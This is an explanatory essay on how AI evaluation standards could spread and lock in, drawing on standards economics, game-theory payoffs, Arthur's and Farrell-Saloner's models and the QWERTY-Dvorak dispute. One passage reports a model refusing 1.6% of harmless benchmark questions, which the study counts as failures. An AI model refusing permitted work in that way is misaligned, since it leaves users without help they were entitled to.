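# Network effects, switching costs and lock-in in AI evaluation standards

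## What AI evaluation standards are and why their spread might sustain itself

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, records its answers and scores them by a rule. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, government institutes and independent laboratories also run them, and organisations that buy AI systems read the results. These parties increasingly use the same software, questions and written guidance. An evaluation standard is a testing method that many of them share, whether or not a formal body has approved it.

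Economists who study standards, from screw threads to internet protocols, have found that a standard often becomes more attractive as more people use it. If AI evaluation works the same way, a method with an early lead could spread and stay in place without anyone enforcing it. This idea is plausible, but it is easy to overstate.

### From a question to a score

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) assembled 544 questions that most people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four.

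To test a model, the researchers send it the question and the picture, without added instructions, web search or the ability to run code. They do this six times because a model's answer can vary. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct one under written rules (on number formats, for instance).

Suppose five of the six answers are right. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of answers that are right, which is 5/6, or 83%. A stricter metric, pass^4, is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right. There are 15 ways to draw four answers from six, and 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so the score drops to 33%. A looser metric, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of the four is right, which is 100%. Kelly and colleagues also group their questions into families of four close variants and multiply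 the four pass^4 scores together, so a single wrong answer lowers the score for the whole family.

These choices change the results substantially. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 95.6% on single tries and 80.5% on the family metric, from the same set of answers. The choice of metric can also change how models rank. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is half a point ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the first measure and 1.4 points behind on the second, though both gaps are well inside the margin of error. The treatment of refusals matters too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because the questions are harmless. Had they counted refusals as correct, the model's family score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

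If two laboratories settled such details differently, nobody could validly compare the numbers they published. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a journalist's phrase and call these "apples-to-oranges comparisons".

### What exactly people share

A test has several layers, and users can converge on one without committing to the rest. The lowest is the evaluation framework, the software that sends the questions, records what the model does and computes the score. Many testers have adopted Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The next layer is the test set, which together with its scoring rule makes a benchmark. Metrics are a separate layer because they can be reused without the questions. For example, Kelly and colleagues took pass^4 from earlier work by Yao and colleagues and applied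 it to new material.

Written procedures cover what the software leaves open, such as how many tries to allow, which tools the model may use and how to handle refusals. The last layer is law. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols. This duty can make all the companies it covers test their models, even if they still disagree about which questions the tests should include.

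### Who adopts a method, and what they get

A developer that reports a score on the test its rivals use shows readers how its model compares. It also gains some credibility, because readers have less reason to suspect that it chose a flattering test. Buyers need the comparison most. Dave and colleagues treat a model's abilities as a credence good, a product whose quality the customer cannot check directly, and published scores supply the missing information. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations are used in procurement guidelines, developers' own reports and public policy.

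Government institutes have a more practical reason to share a framework. According to *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), the UK institute's first stated goal is to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI, and similar bodies elsewhere have similar aims. If two institutes use the same framework, one can run a test that the other wrote, and an engineer who moves between them does not have to learn a new one. Independent evaluators benefit in the same way. They also have a credibility problem, because some of them take money from the companies whose models they test. Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should recuse themselves. Using a familiar method also helps their credibility, because outsiders who know it can repeat the work.

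### The economic vocabulary

A network effect is a gain that each user of a method gets when others use it too. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. In AI evaluation, the effect is direct when readers learn more from a developer's score because another rival has reported on the same test. The indirect effect works through a related market. As more laboratories adopt a framework, more people write tests for it, so the next laboratory to adopt it has more tests to use.

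The installed base of a method is its existing users, along with the results, code and skills they have built on it. For an old benchmark, it includes years of published scores that any new score can be compared with.

A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to another method. Klemperer traces it to investments that are specific to one supplier and would have to be repeated with the next. An evaluator that changes frameworks must rewrite its tests and retrain its staff, and may have to rerun old models to keep its records comparable. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic output, as the accepted standard for its purpose despite known biases. The benchmark's scoring depends on an outside service, the Perspective API, that is due to shut down. Users of the benchmark will have to move to another scorer, and their old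 scores may not be comparable with the new ones.

Switching costs and network effects can both keep a laboratory using an evaluation standard. Switching costs, such as the expense of rewriting code, would exist even if the laboratory were the only one in the world, whereas a network effect arises because others use the same standard.

Path dependence is the dependence of an outcome on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. When users adopt one after another, Klemperer argues, early choices count for too much, because each shifts the incentives of whoever comes next. Had the first popular language-model benchmarks reported pass^4, single-try accuracy might look eccentric today. (The usual illustration is the QWERTY keyboard, about which economists still disagree.)

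Lock-in is a state in which no user gains by abandoning a method on their own, even if all would gain by abandoning it together. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, attribute it to network effects and switching costs, either of which can keep people with their early choices. Users may be locked in to the best method available. It is much easier to show that a method has persisted than to show that it did so despite a better alternative.

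### Two games with different endings

Game theory can describe the logic of lock-in precisely. Suppose two laboratories each choose between method X and method Y. In each cell below, the first number is Laboratory 1's payoff and the second is Laboratory 2's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Laboratory 2 uses X | Laboratory 2 uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory 1 uses X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
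| **Laboratory 1 uses Y** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

This is a coordination problem because each laboratory wants to do what the other does. If both use X, a laboratory that moves to Y alone sees its payoff fall from 3 to 1, so it stays. A laboratory that leaves Y alone also loses. Both outcomes are therefore stable without outside enforcement, even though each laboratory would get one point more if both used Y than if both used X. Getting from X to Y takes a joint move. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, point out that parties who agree on what is better can often solve this by holding a meeting. That works for two laboratories, but it is less clear that it would work for several hundred, each waiting to see whether the others will move.

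Now suppose both have adopted the same test and each must decide whether to apply it honestly or cheat, for example by training its model on the test questions.

| | Laboratory 2 is honest | Laboratory 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory 1 is honest** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Laboratory 1 cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Laboratory 2 is honest, Laboratory 1 gets 4 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If Laboratory 2 cheats, Laboratory 1 gets 2 by cheating and 1 by being honest. Laboratory 1 does better by cheating in both cases, and the same is true for Laboratory 2, so both cheat and get 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoners' dilemma. A meeting would not solve it, because each laboratory would still cheat afterwards.

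The political scientist Arthur Stein built a theory of international agreements on this contrast. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Stein (1982) argues that coordination is self-enforcing, while agreements that solve a prisoners' dilemma need somebody to watch for cheating and secure compliance. Stein calls an agreement self-enforcing only if a party that breaks it is immediately worse off because of its own act, without others having to punish it. Stein rejects a looser usage that also includes agreements that hold because cheats fear losing out later.

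The strict version fits evaluation well. If a developer reports results only on a test nobody else uses, those results can't be compared with other developers' from the day they are published, whereas training on the test questions hurts a developer only if someone finds out. Repeated dealings might still discourage such cheating, since developers release new models often and have reputations to protect, but only when people can detect it.

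Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized writers on cooperation for often treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of collective action and overlooking coordination problems. The word "standard" adds to the confusion because, as Abbott and Snidal show in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, it covers both rules that solve coordination problems and rules that restrain parties with a reason to defect. A single AI benchmark can pose both problems, since developers have to settle on a common test and may then be tempted to defect when using it.

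Many disputes over standards fall between the cases in the tables, because everyone wants a common method but they disagree about which. Farrell and Simcoe describe this case with three quantities. Each party gets *B* if each uses its own favourite method. If they settle on a common method, each gets *C*, and the one whose favourite is chosen gets an extra *D*. With *B* = 1, *C* = 3 and *D* = 2, settling on Laboratory 1's method gives Laboratory 1 a payoff of 5 and Laboratory 2 a payoff of 3. Laboratory 2 would prefer its own method but stays, since leaving would cut its payoff to 1. Once they reach an agreement, it holds as long as *C* exceeds *B*.

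The difficulty arises beforehand and grows with *D*. An installed base is one source of *D*, because a laboratory that has written all its tests for X would much prefer the world to choose X. A developer may also favour the benchmark on which its models do well. Klemperer notes that reaching consensus can be "painfully slow" when adopters want different outcomes.

Adopters can avoid choosing between two competing standards by using both, which Farrell and Simcoe call multi-homing. Laying two railway gauges across a country would be expensive, but a laboratory can run two benchmarks in a week and publish both scores. When using both takes little money or effort, lock-in matters less, and so does losing the dispute over which standard to adopt.

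### The claim, and an objection to it

Together, these ideas imply a testable claim that once enough parties adopt an evaluation method, the rest will adopt it and keep using it without enforcement. The tipping point is the number of adopters beyond which joining them is everyone else's best choice. The claim holds only if the evidence supports it on three separate questions.

1. Does adoption spread by itself? A count of users cannot settle this. Laboratories may all pick one framework because it is good, or because a government asked them to, and neither is a network effect. Later adopters have to join partly because earlier ones did.
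2. Does it last? Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, describe a field that replaces its instruments as a matter of routine, building a new benchmark whenever leading models max out the old one. If so, the software layer may prove much more durable than the test sets that run on it.
3. Do adopters apply the method honestly? Here the second table governs, and nothing in the economics of network effects supplies a reason for optimism. Wide adoption may even make cheating more tempting, since more people look at the score.

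Abdu and Jacobs dispute an assumption behind all three, that evaluations resemble standards. They start from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. In other industries, people agree on the standard first, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. In AI, they argue, evaluations come before any agreement and then take its place. A company can publish a "safety" score even though nobody has settled what safety requires or what score would be enough. New benchmarks keep appearing, there is little consensus on which suits which purpose, and companies can choose among them strategically. In their view, calling such tests standards gives them authority without the deliberation needed to justify it.

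Much of that complaint concerns legitimacy, and a method can be common without being legitimate. *The Benchmark Trap* finds that many benchmarks have become de facto standards without formal approval, and Abdu and Jacobs themselves quote two scholars, Will Orr and Edward Kang, on how stubbornly benchmarks resist change. The point about strategic choice is more damaging because it bears directly on the payoffs. Everything above assumes that *C* exceeds *B*, meaning that a party does better using the same method as others than using its favourite alone. A developer with hundreds of benchmarks to pick from may do better alone, in which case there is no coordination problem and no reason to converge. This probably varies by layer, since a developer gains little from using unusual software but a good deal from choosing a test on which its own model comes first.

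## Economic models of how standards spread and persist

A payoff table for two laboratories shows that they could both settle on either of two methods. It does not show which method they will choose, or how a group of ten or a hundred laboratories would move from the worse method to the better one. Economists studied both questions in the 1980s, mostly with telephones, computers and video recorders in mind. Their models differ mainly in what users know and in who can still change their mind.

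### When expectations pick the winner

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied firms whose products are identical except for the size of their networks. Each customer buys one unit or nothing, and has to choose before knowing how many other people will buy the same brand. A customer will pay at most *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is what the product would be worth to that customer if nobody else used it, and *v*(*y*) is the value added by a network of *y* expected users. The value of *r* varies from person to person, but *v* is the same function for everyone. Each additional user increases *v* by less than the one before. The firms take customers' expectations as given and decide how much to sell. Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which those expectations prove correct.

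Suppose two firms have no production costs. The customer who most wants the product values it at 10 without a network, and there is one customer for each point below that. A network of ten users adds 10 to what anyone will pay. (The numbers here and in later examples are invented.) If everybody expects the first firm to get ten customers and the second firm none, the first firm does best by selling ten units at a price of 10. The last of those buyers cares almost nothing for the product itself and pays for the network. The second firm has no network to offer, so it could win that buyer only by giving its product away, and it stays out. This fulfills the customers' expectation. The same would happen with the firms swapped, and customers could also expect an even split and get one.

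So the same products and costs can produce very different markets. But one firm can hold the whole market in this way only if *v*(*A*) is at least *A*, where *A* is the value the keenest customer places on the product alone. If network effects are weaker than that, a rival with no network can still find buyers.

A developer choosing a benchmark must similarly guess which scores readers will look for next year. A respected institute might therefore lead the field to adopt a benchmark just by changing what others expect. Katz and Shapiro suggest that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain its rapid rise in personal computers. They also mention that customers may treat a large market share as a sign of quality. A laboratory that chooses a popular benchmark for this reason looks just like one that chooses it because it benefits from others using it.

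If all the products in Katz and Shapiro's model work together, customers join the same network whichever brand they buy. The model then has only one outcome, and total sales are higher than under any incompatible arrangement. But firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, because smaller rivals would share their advantage. This model covers a single period. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modelled competition over time and found that compatibility can last. In their model, firms with installed bases of similar size choose to be compatible as long as network effects are not too strong. If one firm pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm prices aggressively to narrow the gap until compatibility suits both again.

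### When the order of arrival picks the winner

Alfred Marshall recognized in the nineteenth century that if several firms' costs all fall as they grow, one firm takes over the industry, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur (1983) tried to say more about which competitor wins by following adopters one at a time in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1989.

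In Arthur's model, users choose between technologies A and B in the order they arrive, and keep what they choose. Half are R types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S types, who naturally prefer B. To an R type, technology A is worth *a* + *r* × *n*, where *a* is its value with no other users, *n* is the number of earlier adopters and *r* is the value each of them adds. The other payoffs have the same form. Nobody owns or prices either technology. Users know all the payoffs when they choose, and an observer knows everything except the order in which the two types arrive. Arthur calls these accidents of timing "historical small events".

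Suppose R types value A 3.5 points above B, S types value B 3.5 points above A, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first all users pick their favourites, so A's lead rises by one with each R type and falls by one with each S type, like a running count of heads and tails. Once A leads by four, S types also get more from A, so everyone who comes later chooses it. A lead of four for B has the same effect in B's favour. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, calls these thresholds absorbing barriers, or points of no return. The count eventually reaches one of them, so one technology always takes over. Each has an even chance at the start, but if the first two users are R types, A's chance rises to 75%.

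Popularity helps less than one might expect. If 60% of arrivals are R types, B still wins about one time in six.

In Arthur's two other cases, the technologies end up with equal shares. If adoption does not change a technology's value, each type keeps choosing its favourite. If adoption lowers the value, users move towards whichever technology is behind. Early accidents decide the result only when returns increase. Once they have, a small subsidy will not reverse it, because the gap widens with every new adopter. When A leads by 20 in the example, even an S type gets 16.5 points more from A.

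Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the prevailing view, that markets choose the best technology, holds only under certain conditions. Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win, but not how often this happens. Some lock-ins are probably harmless. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turn anticlockwise. That convention died out after about 1550, and its disappearance doesn't seem to have harmed anyone.

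Lock-in may also fail if further adoption stops adding gains. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive when their gains from adoption level off at different heights. This seems relevant to evaluation software, where the hundredth laboratory to adopt a framework will probably find fewer new bugs and contribute fewer new tests than the fifth did.

### Ten evaluators and a better method

Users in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, but evaluators can. Suppose ten evaluators use an old method when a better one appears. Each evaluator gets the value of the method itself, plus 1 for every other evaluator who uses it. The old method is worth 4 by itself, the new one is worth 8, and the switching cost is 2.

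If all ten stay, each gets 4 + 9 = 13. One that leaves alone gets 8 − 2 = 6. If all ten move, each gets 8 + 9 − 2 = 15. An evaluator's best choice depends on how many others have already moved:

| Others who have moved | Payoff from moving | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 4 |

Moving is worthwhile once four others have moved, so four is the tipping point. Below that number, everyone stays, even though all ten would gain 2 points if they moved together.

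Most of the lock-in comes from the network effect. An evaluator that switches alone gains 4 points from the better method but loses 9 points of network benefit and 2 in switching costs. Even if switching were free, it would get 8 by switching alone, compared with 13 by staying. Without the network effect, it would switch at once, because the better method would give it 6 after switching costs, compared with 4 for the current one.

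The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found in 1985 that a standard cannot trap an industry like this if all firms have the same preferences, know each other's payoffs and decide in turn. With ten evaluators, if the first nine have moved, the tenth gets 15 by moving and 4 by staying, so it moves. The ninth can predict this. If the first eight have moved, it will get 15 by moving, while staying never brings any evaluator more than 13, so it moves too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier evaluator, back to the first, which moves because it knows that the other nine will follow.

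This escape depends on certainty about what others will do. Farrell and Saloner also considered two firms that each know how much they like the new technology but not how much the other does. A very keen firm switches immediately, while a moderately keen one switches only if the other has gone first. When both are moderately keen, neither switches, even though both might have gained. This is excess inertia, where users stay with an old standard although moving together to a new one would be better for them overall.

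A little doubt is enough to keep the ten evaluators from moving. Suppose the first thinks that the second, third and fourth each have a 90% chance of following when their turn comes, but that one refusal will stop everyone after it from moving. If all three follow, the group has passed the tipping point and the rest will move too. The first evaluator's expected payoff from moving is then about 12.8, slightly less than the 13 it gets by staying. To move, it needs to be about 91% sure of each follower. Farrell and Klemperer similarly caution that moving in turn removes the starkest traps "if one trusts long chains of backward induction".

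Talking first helps when both firms are willing to change but unsure of each other. It can also stop a worthwhile change, if a keen firm learns that the other is opposed and decides not to change alone.

### Newcomers and stranded users

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers what happens when the transition has to be gradual. In one of its models, a new technology appears unexpectedly. Existing users cannot leave the old one, but newcomers keep arriving and can choose either. Those who choose the new technology start with a small network and have to wait for it to grow.

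A newcomer who chooses the new technology benefits later arrivals, who find a larger network, but harms existing users of the old technology, whose network stops growing. Newcomers have no reason to consider either effect. If the benefit to later arrivals is larger than the harm to existing users, too few people may choose the new technology, which is called excess inertia. The opposite case is excess momentum, in which users move to a new standard even though the loss to those left on the old one outweighs the gain.

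Lai (2009), in *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"*, works through a simple version of the model in which benefits rise linearly with the number of users. The table below applies it to two invented cases, with one newcomer arriving each year and future benefits discounted at 10% a year.

| | Case 1: excess momentum | Case 2: excess inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users of the old method | 20 | 10 |
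| Old method's yearly benefit | 1 per user | 40, plus 1 per user |
| New method's yearly benefit | 35, plus 1 per user | 5, plus 4 per user |
| First newcomer's total from the new method | 350 if nobody follows | 450 if everybody follows |
| First newcomer's total from the old method | 300 if everybody follows | 500 if nobody follows |
| What newcomers choose | New | Old |
| Effect of a change on newcomers | +1,500 | +1,500 |
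| Effect of a change on existing users | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Net effect of a change | −500 | +500 |

In Case 1, newcomers choose the new method even if they expect nobody to follow them. They gain, but the 20 existing users lose more. In Case 2, the first newcomer refuses the new method even if everybody would follow. A change would benefit those who came after the fifth year, but the earliest arrivals would lose up to 150 points each, so the early arrivals have no reason to switch.

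In AI evaluation, where new tests appear often, momentum may matter as much as inertia, though discussions of lock-in tend to concentrate on inertia. When developers drop a benchmark, a laboratory with years of results on it has fewer new scores to compare with its own, and the developers have little reason to consider that loss.

Farrell and Saloner's other model has no newcomers, only two existing users who each get occasional random chances to switch. Suppose each user gets a chance once a year on average, and benefits are again discounted at 10% a year. Sharing the old technology is worth 0 a year to each user, and sharing the new one is worth 1. Being alone on the new technology is worth −4 a year, and being left alone on the old one is worth −1. A user who switches first can expect a total discounted benefit of about 5.5, because the other will follow at the next opportunity. A user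 who waits to go second can expect about 7.4. Both users would rather switch first than stay on the old technology together forever, but each prefers to go second. Economists call this the penguin effect, after penguins that wait at the edge of the ice for another to dive in. In this example, both users usually still switch, but late.

A technology's sponsor can exploit these dynamics by announcing a product early. Some new users then wait for it, so the new network starts larger and the old one stops growing sooner. The owner of the old technology can respond with a temporary price cut, which attracts new users until the old technology's installed base is too large to challenge. Farrell and Saloner find that either tactic may help or harm users overall. An institute could easily announce a future evaluation framework, but the maintainers of a free framework could not respond by cutting its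 price.

### Decay, converters and selective reporting

The ten evaluators stay with the old method because 13 is more than 6. Several changes could alter that comparison.

A benchmark loses value through saturation, when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose the old method's own value falls while everything else stays the same. An evaluator that stays with all the others gets that value plus 9, so moving first is worthwhile only if the value drops below −3, which would make the test worse than useless, for instance because it misleads people. The tipping point falls before then. When the old method's own value reaches 0, moving becomes worthwhile after two others have moved, instead of four.

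This probably overstates how long a saturated benchmark would last, because saturation should reduce the network benefit too. Readers learn little from comparing two scores of 98%. Suppose the old method's own value is 0 and each of the nine other users adds only 0.6. Staying then brings 5.4 and switching alone brings 6, so an evaluator will switch even if no one else does.

A converter, also called a gateway or adapter, lets users of one standard work with material made for another, such as a program that runs tests written for one evaluation framework on a different one. In the original example, an evaluator that leaves alone loses 1 point of benefit from each of the nine others. If a converter cuts that loss to 0.2, the evaluator still gets 0.8 from each, and its payoff is 8 + 7.2 − 2 = 13.2. This is slightly more than the 13 it gets by staying, so it gains by moving immediately, and each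 move makes the next more attractive. With a less effective converter that leaves a loss of 0.3 per user, a lone mover would get only 12.3, and the evaluators would stay locked in.

Someone also has to build the converter. If it costs 5 points, no evaluator will build it alone, because each gains only 2, even though the group gains 20. Katz and Shapiro find a similar problem among firms. When two incompatible networks start out equal, the firms have too little incentive to build an adapter, because their rivals and customers get part of the benefit. A firm with a small network may have too much incentive, because an adapter lets it take customers from a larger rival, a gain with no matching benefit to society.

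Converters also have practical limits. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Atari built one to let its users play Nintendo games, but Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights in a chip inside each game. They also mention that device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to printers and keyboards, are widely thought to be the most common cause of system failures. A common standard may work better than a converter for a heavily used connection. An imperfect converter is a particular problem in evaluation because a small change in how a test runs can change the score.

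Stable adoption of a method does not imply that its users report results honestly. Suppose one of ten evaluators or developers using a method publishes only the results that suit it. It keeps all 9 points of network benefit because the others still use the method, and it gains 1 point from looking better, so its payoff rises from 13 to 14. The value of its results to each of the other nine drops from 1 to 0.7, so they lose 2.7 points in total. If all ten do the same, each gets 4 + 6.3 + 1 = 11.3, less than the 13 from honest reporting. A user who left on its own would still get only 6, so all ten keep using the method.

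### Four routes to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe distinguish four ways a group can reach compatibility: a standards war, negotiation, a decision by a dominant party, and converters or multi-homing (using several systems at once).

In a standards war, supporters of rival technologies compete for early adopters, and each side hopes the market will tip its way. The contest can be quick, but users may also delay adopting either technology for fear of choosing the loser. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that DVD adoption slowed for a time after a rival format, DIVX, was announced.

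A standards war can also end in a split. Suppose two new methods appear, each with an own value of 8, and five of the ten evaluators move to each. Every evaluator then gets 8 + 4 − 2 = 10, which is less than the 13 they started with. None of them gains by moving again, because an evaluator now gets 8 + 4 = 12 by staying, with the switching cost already incurred, and would get 8 + 5 − 2 = 11 by joining the other group. Sometimes a split does little harm. Image formats such as JPEG, GIF and PNG coexist because they suit different purposes, and in some wars the network effects turn out to have been weak.

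Negotiation usually takes place in standard-setting organisations, many of which require a large majority and a formal answer to objections. Most cannot enforce their standards, so they rely on persuasion and network effects. Their endorsement still seems to matter. Farrell and Simcoe cite research showing that patents disclosed during standard-setting receive more citations after an organisation endorses the standard. The main drawback of negotiation is delay, especially where participants can block each other's proposals.

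The ten evaluators all prefer the new method, so each could commit to switching if at least four others do. Nobody would then risk switching alone. Farrell and Klemperer describe such conditional contracts as promising in theory but rarely used.

A dominant party can act faster. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Walmart, which helped to standardise radio-frequency identification chips by committing to one specification. A government that funds four of the ten evaluators could have the same effect by moving those four together. The fifth would then get 10 by moving and 9 by staying, so it would move, and the others would follow without being told to. But the dominant party may choose badly. Farrell and Simcoe warn that governments may lack expertise, serve the industry's interests, or lock users in to the standard they support.

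Converters let users keep their preferred systems without agreeing on a common standard. Multi-homing, or using several systems at once, has a similar effect, though each additional system adds to the cost.

These routes are often combined. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model in which a committee reaches a common standard more often than a standards war does, but more slowly. Allowing both at once captures some of the advantages of each. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, works in roughly this way under the motto "rough consensus and running code". Farrell and Simcoe are cautious about how well such combinations perform, because there is little systematic evidence comparing the routes.

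### Where free evaluation tools differ

Most of these economists were modeling markets with paying customers and competing sellers. Many evaluation frameworks and benchmarks are free, and their makers may want citations, influence or better safety testing more than revenue, so some of the economists' results apply to them better than others.

Farrell and Klemperer describe a "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern in markets with switching costs. Sellers attract customers with low prices and raise prices later, knowing that customers will find it expensive to leave. Competition for new customers can give them some of the later profit in advance, but often not all of it. The maintainers of a free framework cannot exploit their users in this way. If the code is open, users who dislike a change can also copy the software and maintain their own version.

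Katz and Shapiro's explanation of why firms with large networks resist compatibility is also weaker here. A firm that sells a product loses profit when customers can easily use a rival's. A public institute that gives its framework away loses no sales, and it may be glad if tests written for the framework run elsewhere. But a developer whose models do well on a benchmark may resist a change, even though nobody pays for the test.

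Free tools also lack a mechanism that can help a better newcomer in a commercial market. A firm with a superior product can sell it below cost at first because it expects to make the money back once the market tips. Farrell and Klemperer note that this can offset the excessive influence of early adopters. Developers of a better free benchmark have no such profits to look forward to. A government or charity could provide the subsidy instead by paying engineers to rewrite old tests or rerun old models. In the ten-evaluator example, it could promise to compensate anyone who moved and ended up alone, and it would owe nothing if everyone believed the promise and moved.

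Arthur's assumptions fit better on this point, since both technologies in that model are free and open to all. The model fits less well in assuming that each user makes one permanent choice, an assumption Farrell and Saloner also make about newcomers in their 1986 model. An evaluator can add a new method and keep the old one. Suppose it then gets the new method's own value of 8 and the full network benefit of 9, and adopting the new method costs 2. Its payoff is 15 minus the cost of running the old method alongside the new one, so using both beats staying with the old method alone whenever that running cost is below 2. This may often be true of a benchmark, but it is less likely for a framework, where the laboratory would have to maintain its tests in two sets of code.

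## The QWERTY keyboard and railway gauge disputes

In the models, users can become stuck with an inferior standard, but only historical evidence can establish whether this has happened. Economists have argued mostly about the QWERTY keyboard, which for years was the favourite example of a market settling on the wrong product. The history of railway gauges (the distance between the rails) is less disputed and in some ways better evidence.

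### How QWERTY took over

The debate began with a short paper by an economic historian, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). It traced the keyboard to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine, each key swung a metal arm, or typebar, up against the underside of the paper. Typists could not see what they were printing, and typebars tended to jam when they struck in quick succession. The keys were first arranged alphabetically, and Sholes spent years rearranging them to reduce jams. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production in 1873 and made the last changes, which put every letter of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

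QWERTY's lead was still tiny at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival designs had no typebars to jam. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, has the letters to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

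David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed for Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Three conditions then locked QWERTY in.

- **Technical interrelatedness.** The parts of a system are useful only if they fit together. A typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire typists who knew its keyboard, and a typist's training was worth more if many offices had matching machines.
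- **Economies of scale.** QWERTY became cheaper to use as it spread, because each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave the next typist a reason to learn the layout. David compares this to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn holds one red ball and one black, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With strong enough feedback, one colour ends up with nearly the whole urn, but nobody can say beforehand which.
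- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** Typists could not cheaply relearn their skill, while manufacturers could cheaply change their keys. The manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

An evaluation framework could meet all three conditions, since tests have to be compatible with the software that runs them, just as typists' training had to match the layout of their keyboards.

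None of this implies that QWERTY is a bad keyboard, but David also wrote that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". His evidence concerned a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the Dvorak keyboard's extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

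### Was the Dvorak keyboard better?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis could not find the Navy's report at the Library of Congress or the National Archives, but eventually found a copy at Dvorak International. They used it to attack David's account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and restated their case for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), published in Reason. The Navy had retrained one group of typists on Dvorak machines and given another group more training on QWERTY.

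| | Dvorak group | QWERTY group |
|---|---|---|
| Typists | 14 | 18 |
| Starting speed (words per minute) | 32 | 29 |
| Reported gain | 75% | 28% |
| How the Navy measured the gain | First test against last test | Average of first four tests against average of last four |
| Intelligence and dexterity scores | Reported | Not reported |
| Typewriters | Newly overhauled | Condition unknown |

Averaging the first four tests raised the QWERTY group's measured starting speed, because the typists were already improving. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Doubling that gain of about 8 words per minute would still leave it short of the Dvorak group's 24, so the averaging does not explain the whole difference. A more basic problem is that nobody can tell whether the groups were comparable. The Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity but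 started well below the Navy's standard of competence, so they probably had more room to improve than most.

Dvorak also had an interest in the result. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak ran the 1944 trial personally, as the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Dvorak owned the keyboard patent and had received at least $130,000 in research money from the Carnegie Commission for Education.

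Liebowitz and Margolis add that the Navy's figures imply a return of about 2,200% a year on retraining, which employers with large typing pools would hardly have ignored. David's point about portable skills partly answers this, but with a ten-day payback, an employer would need to keep a retrained typist for only a few weeks to profit.

Strong ran a better-controlled study in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the agency that manages the US government's offices and supplies. Ten government typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days, or 100 hours, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill began a parallel course on their usual keyboard. The QWERTY typists improved faster. Strong concluded that Dvorak retraining would never pay for itself and advised the government to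 give its typists more QWERTY training instead.

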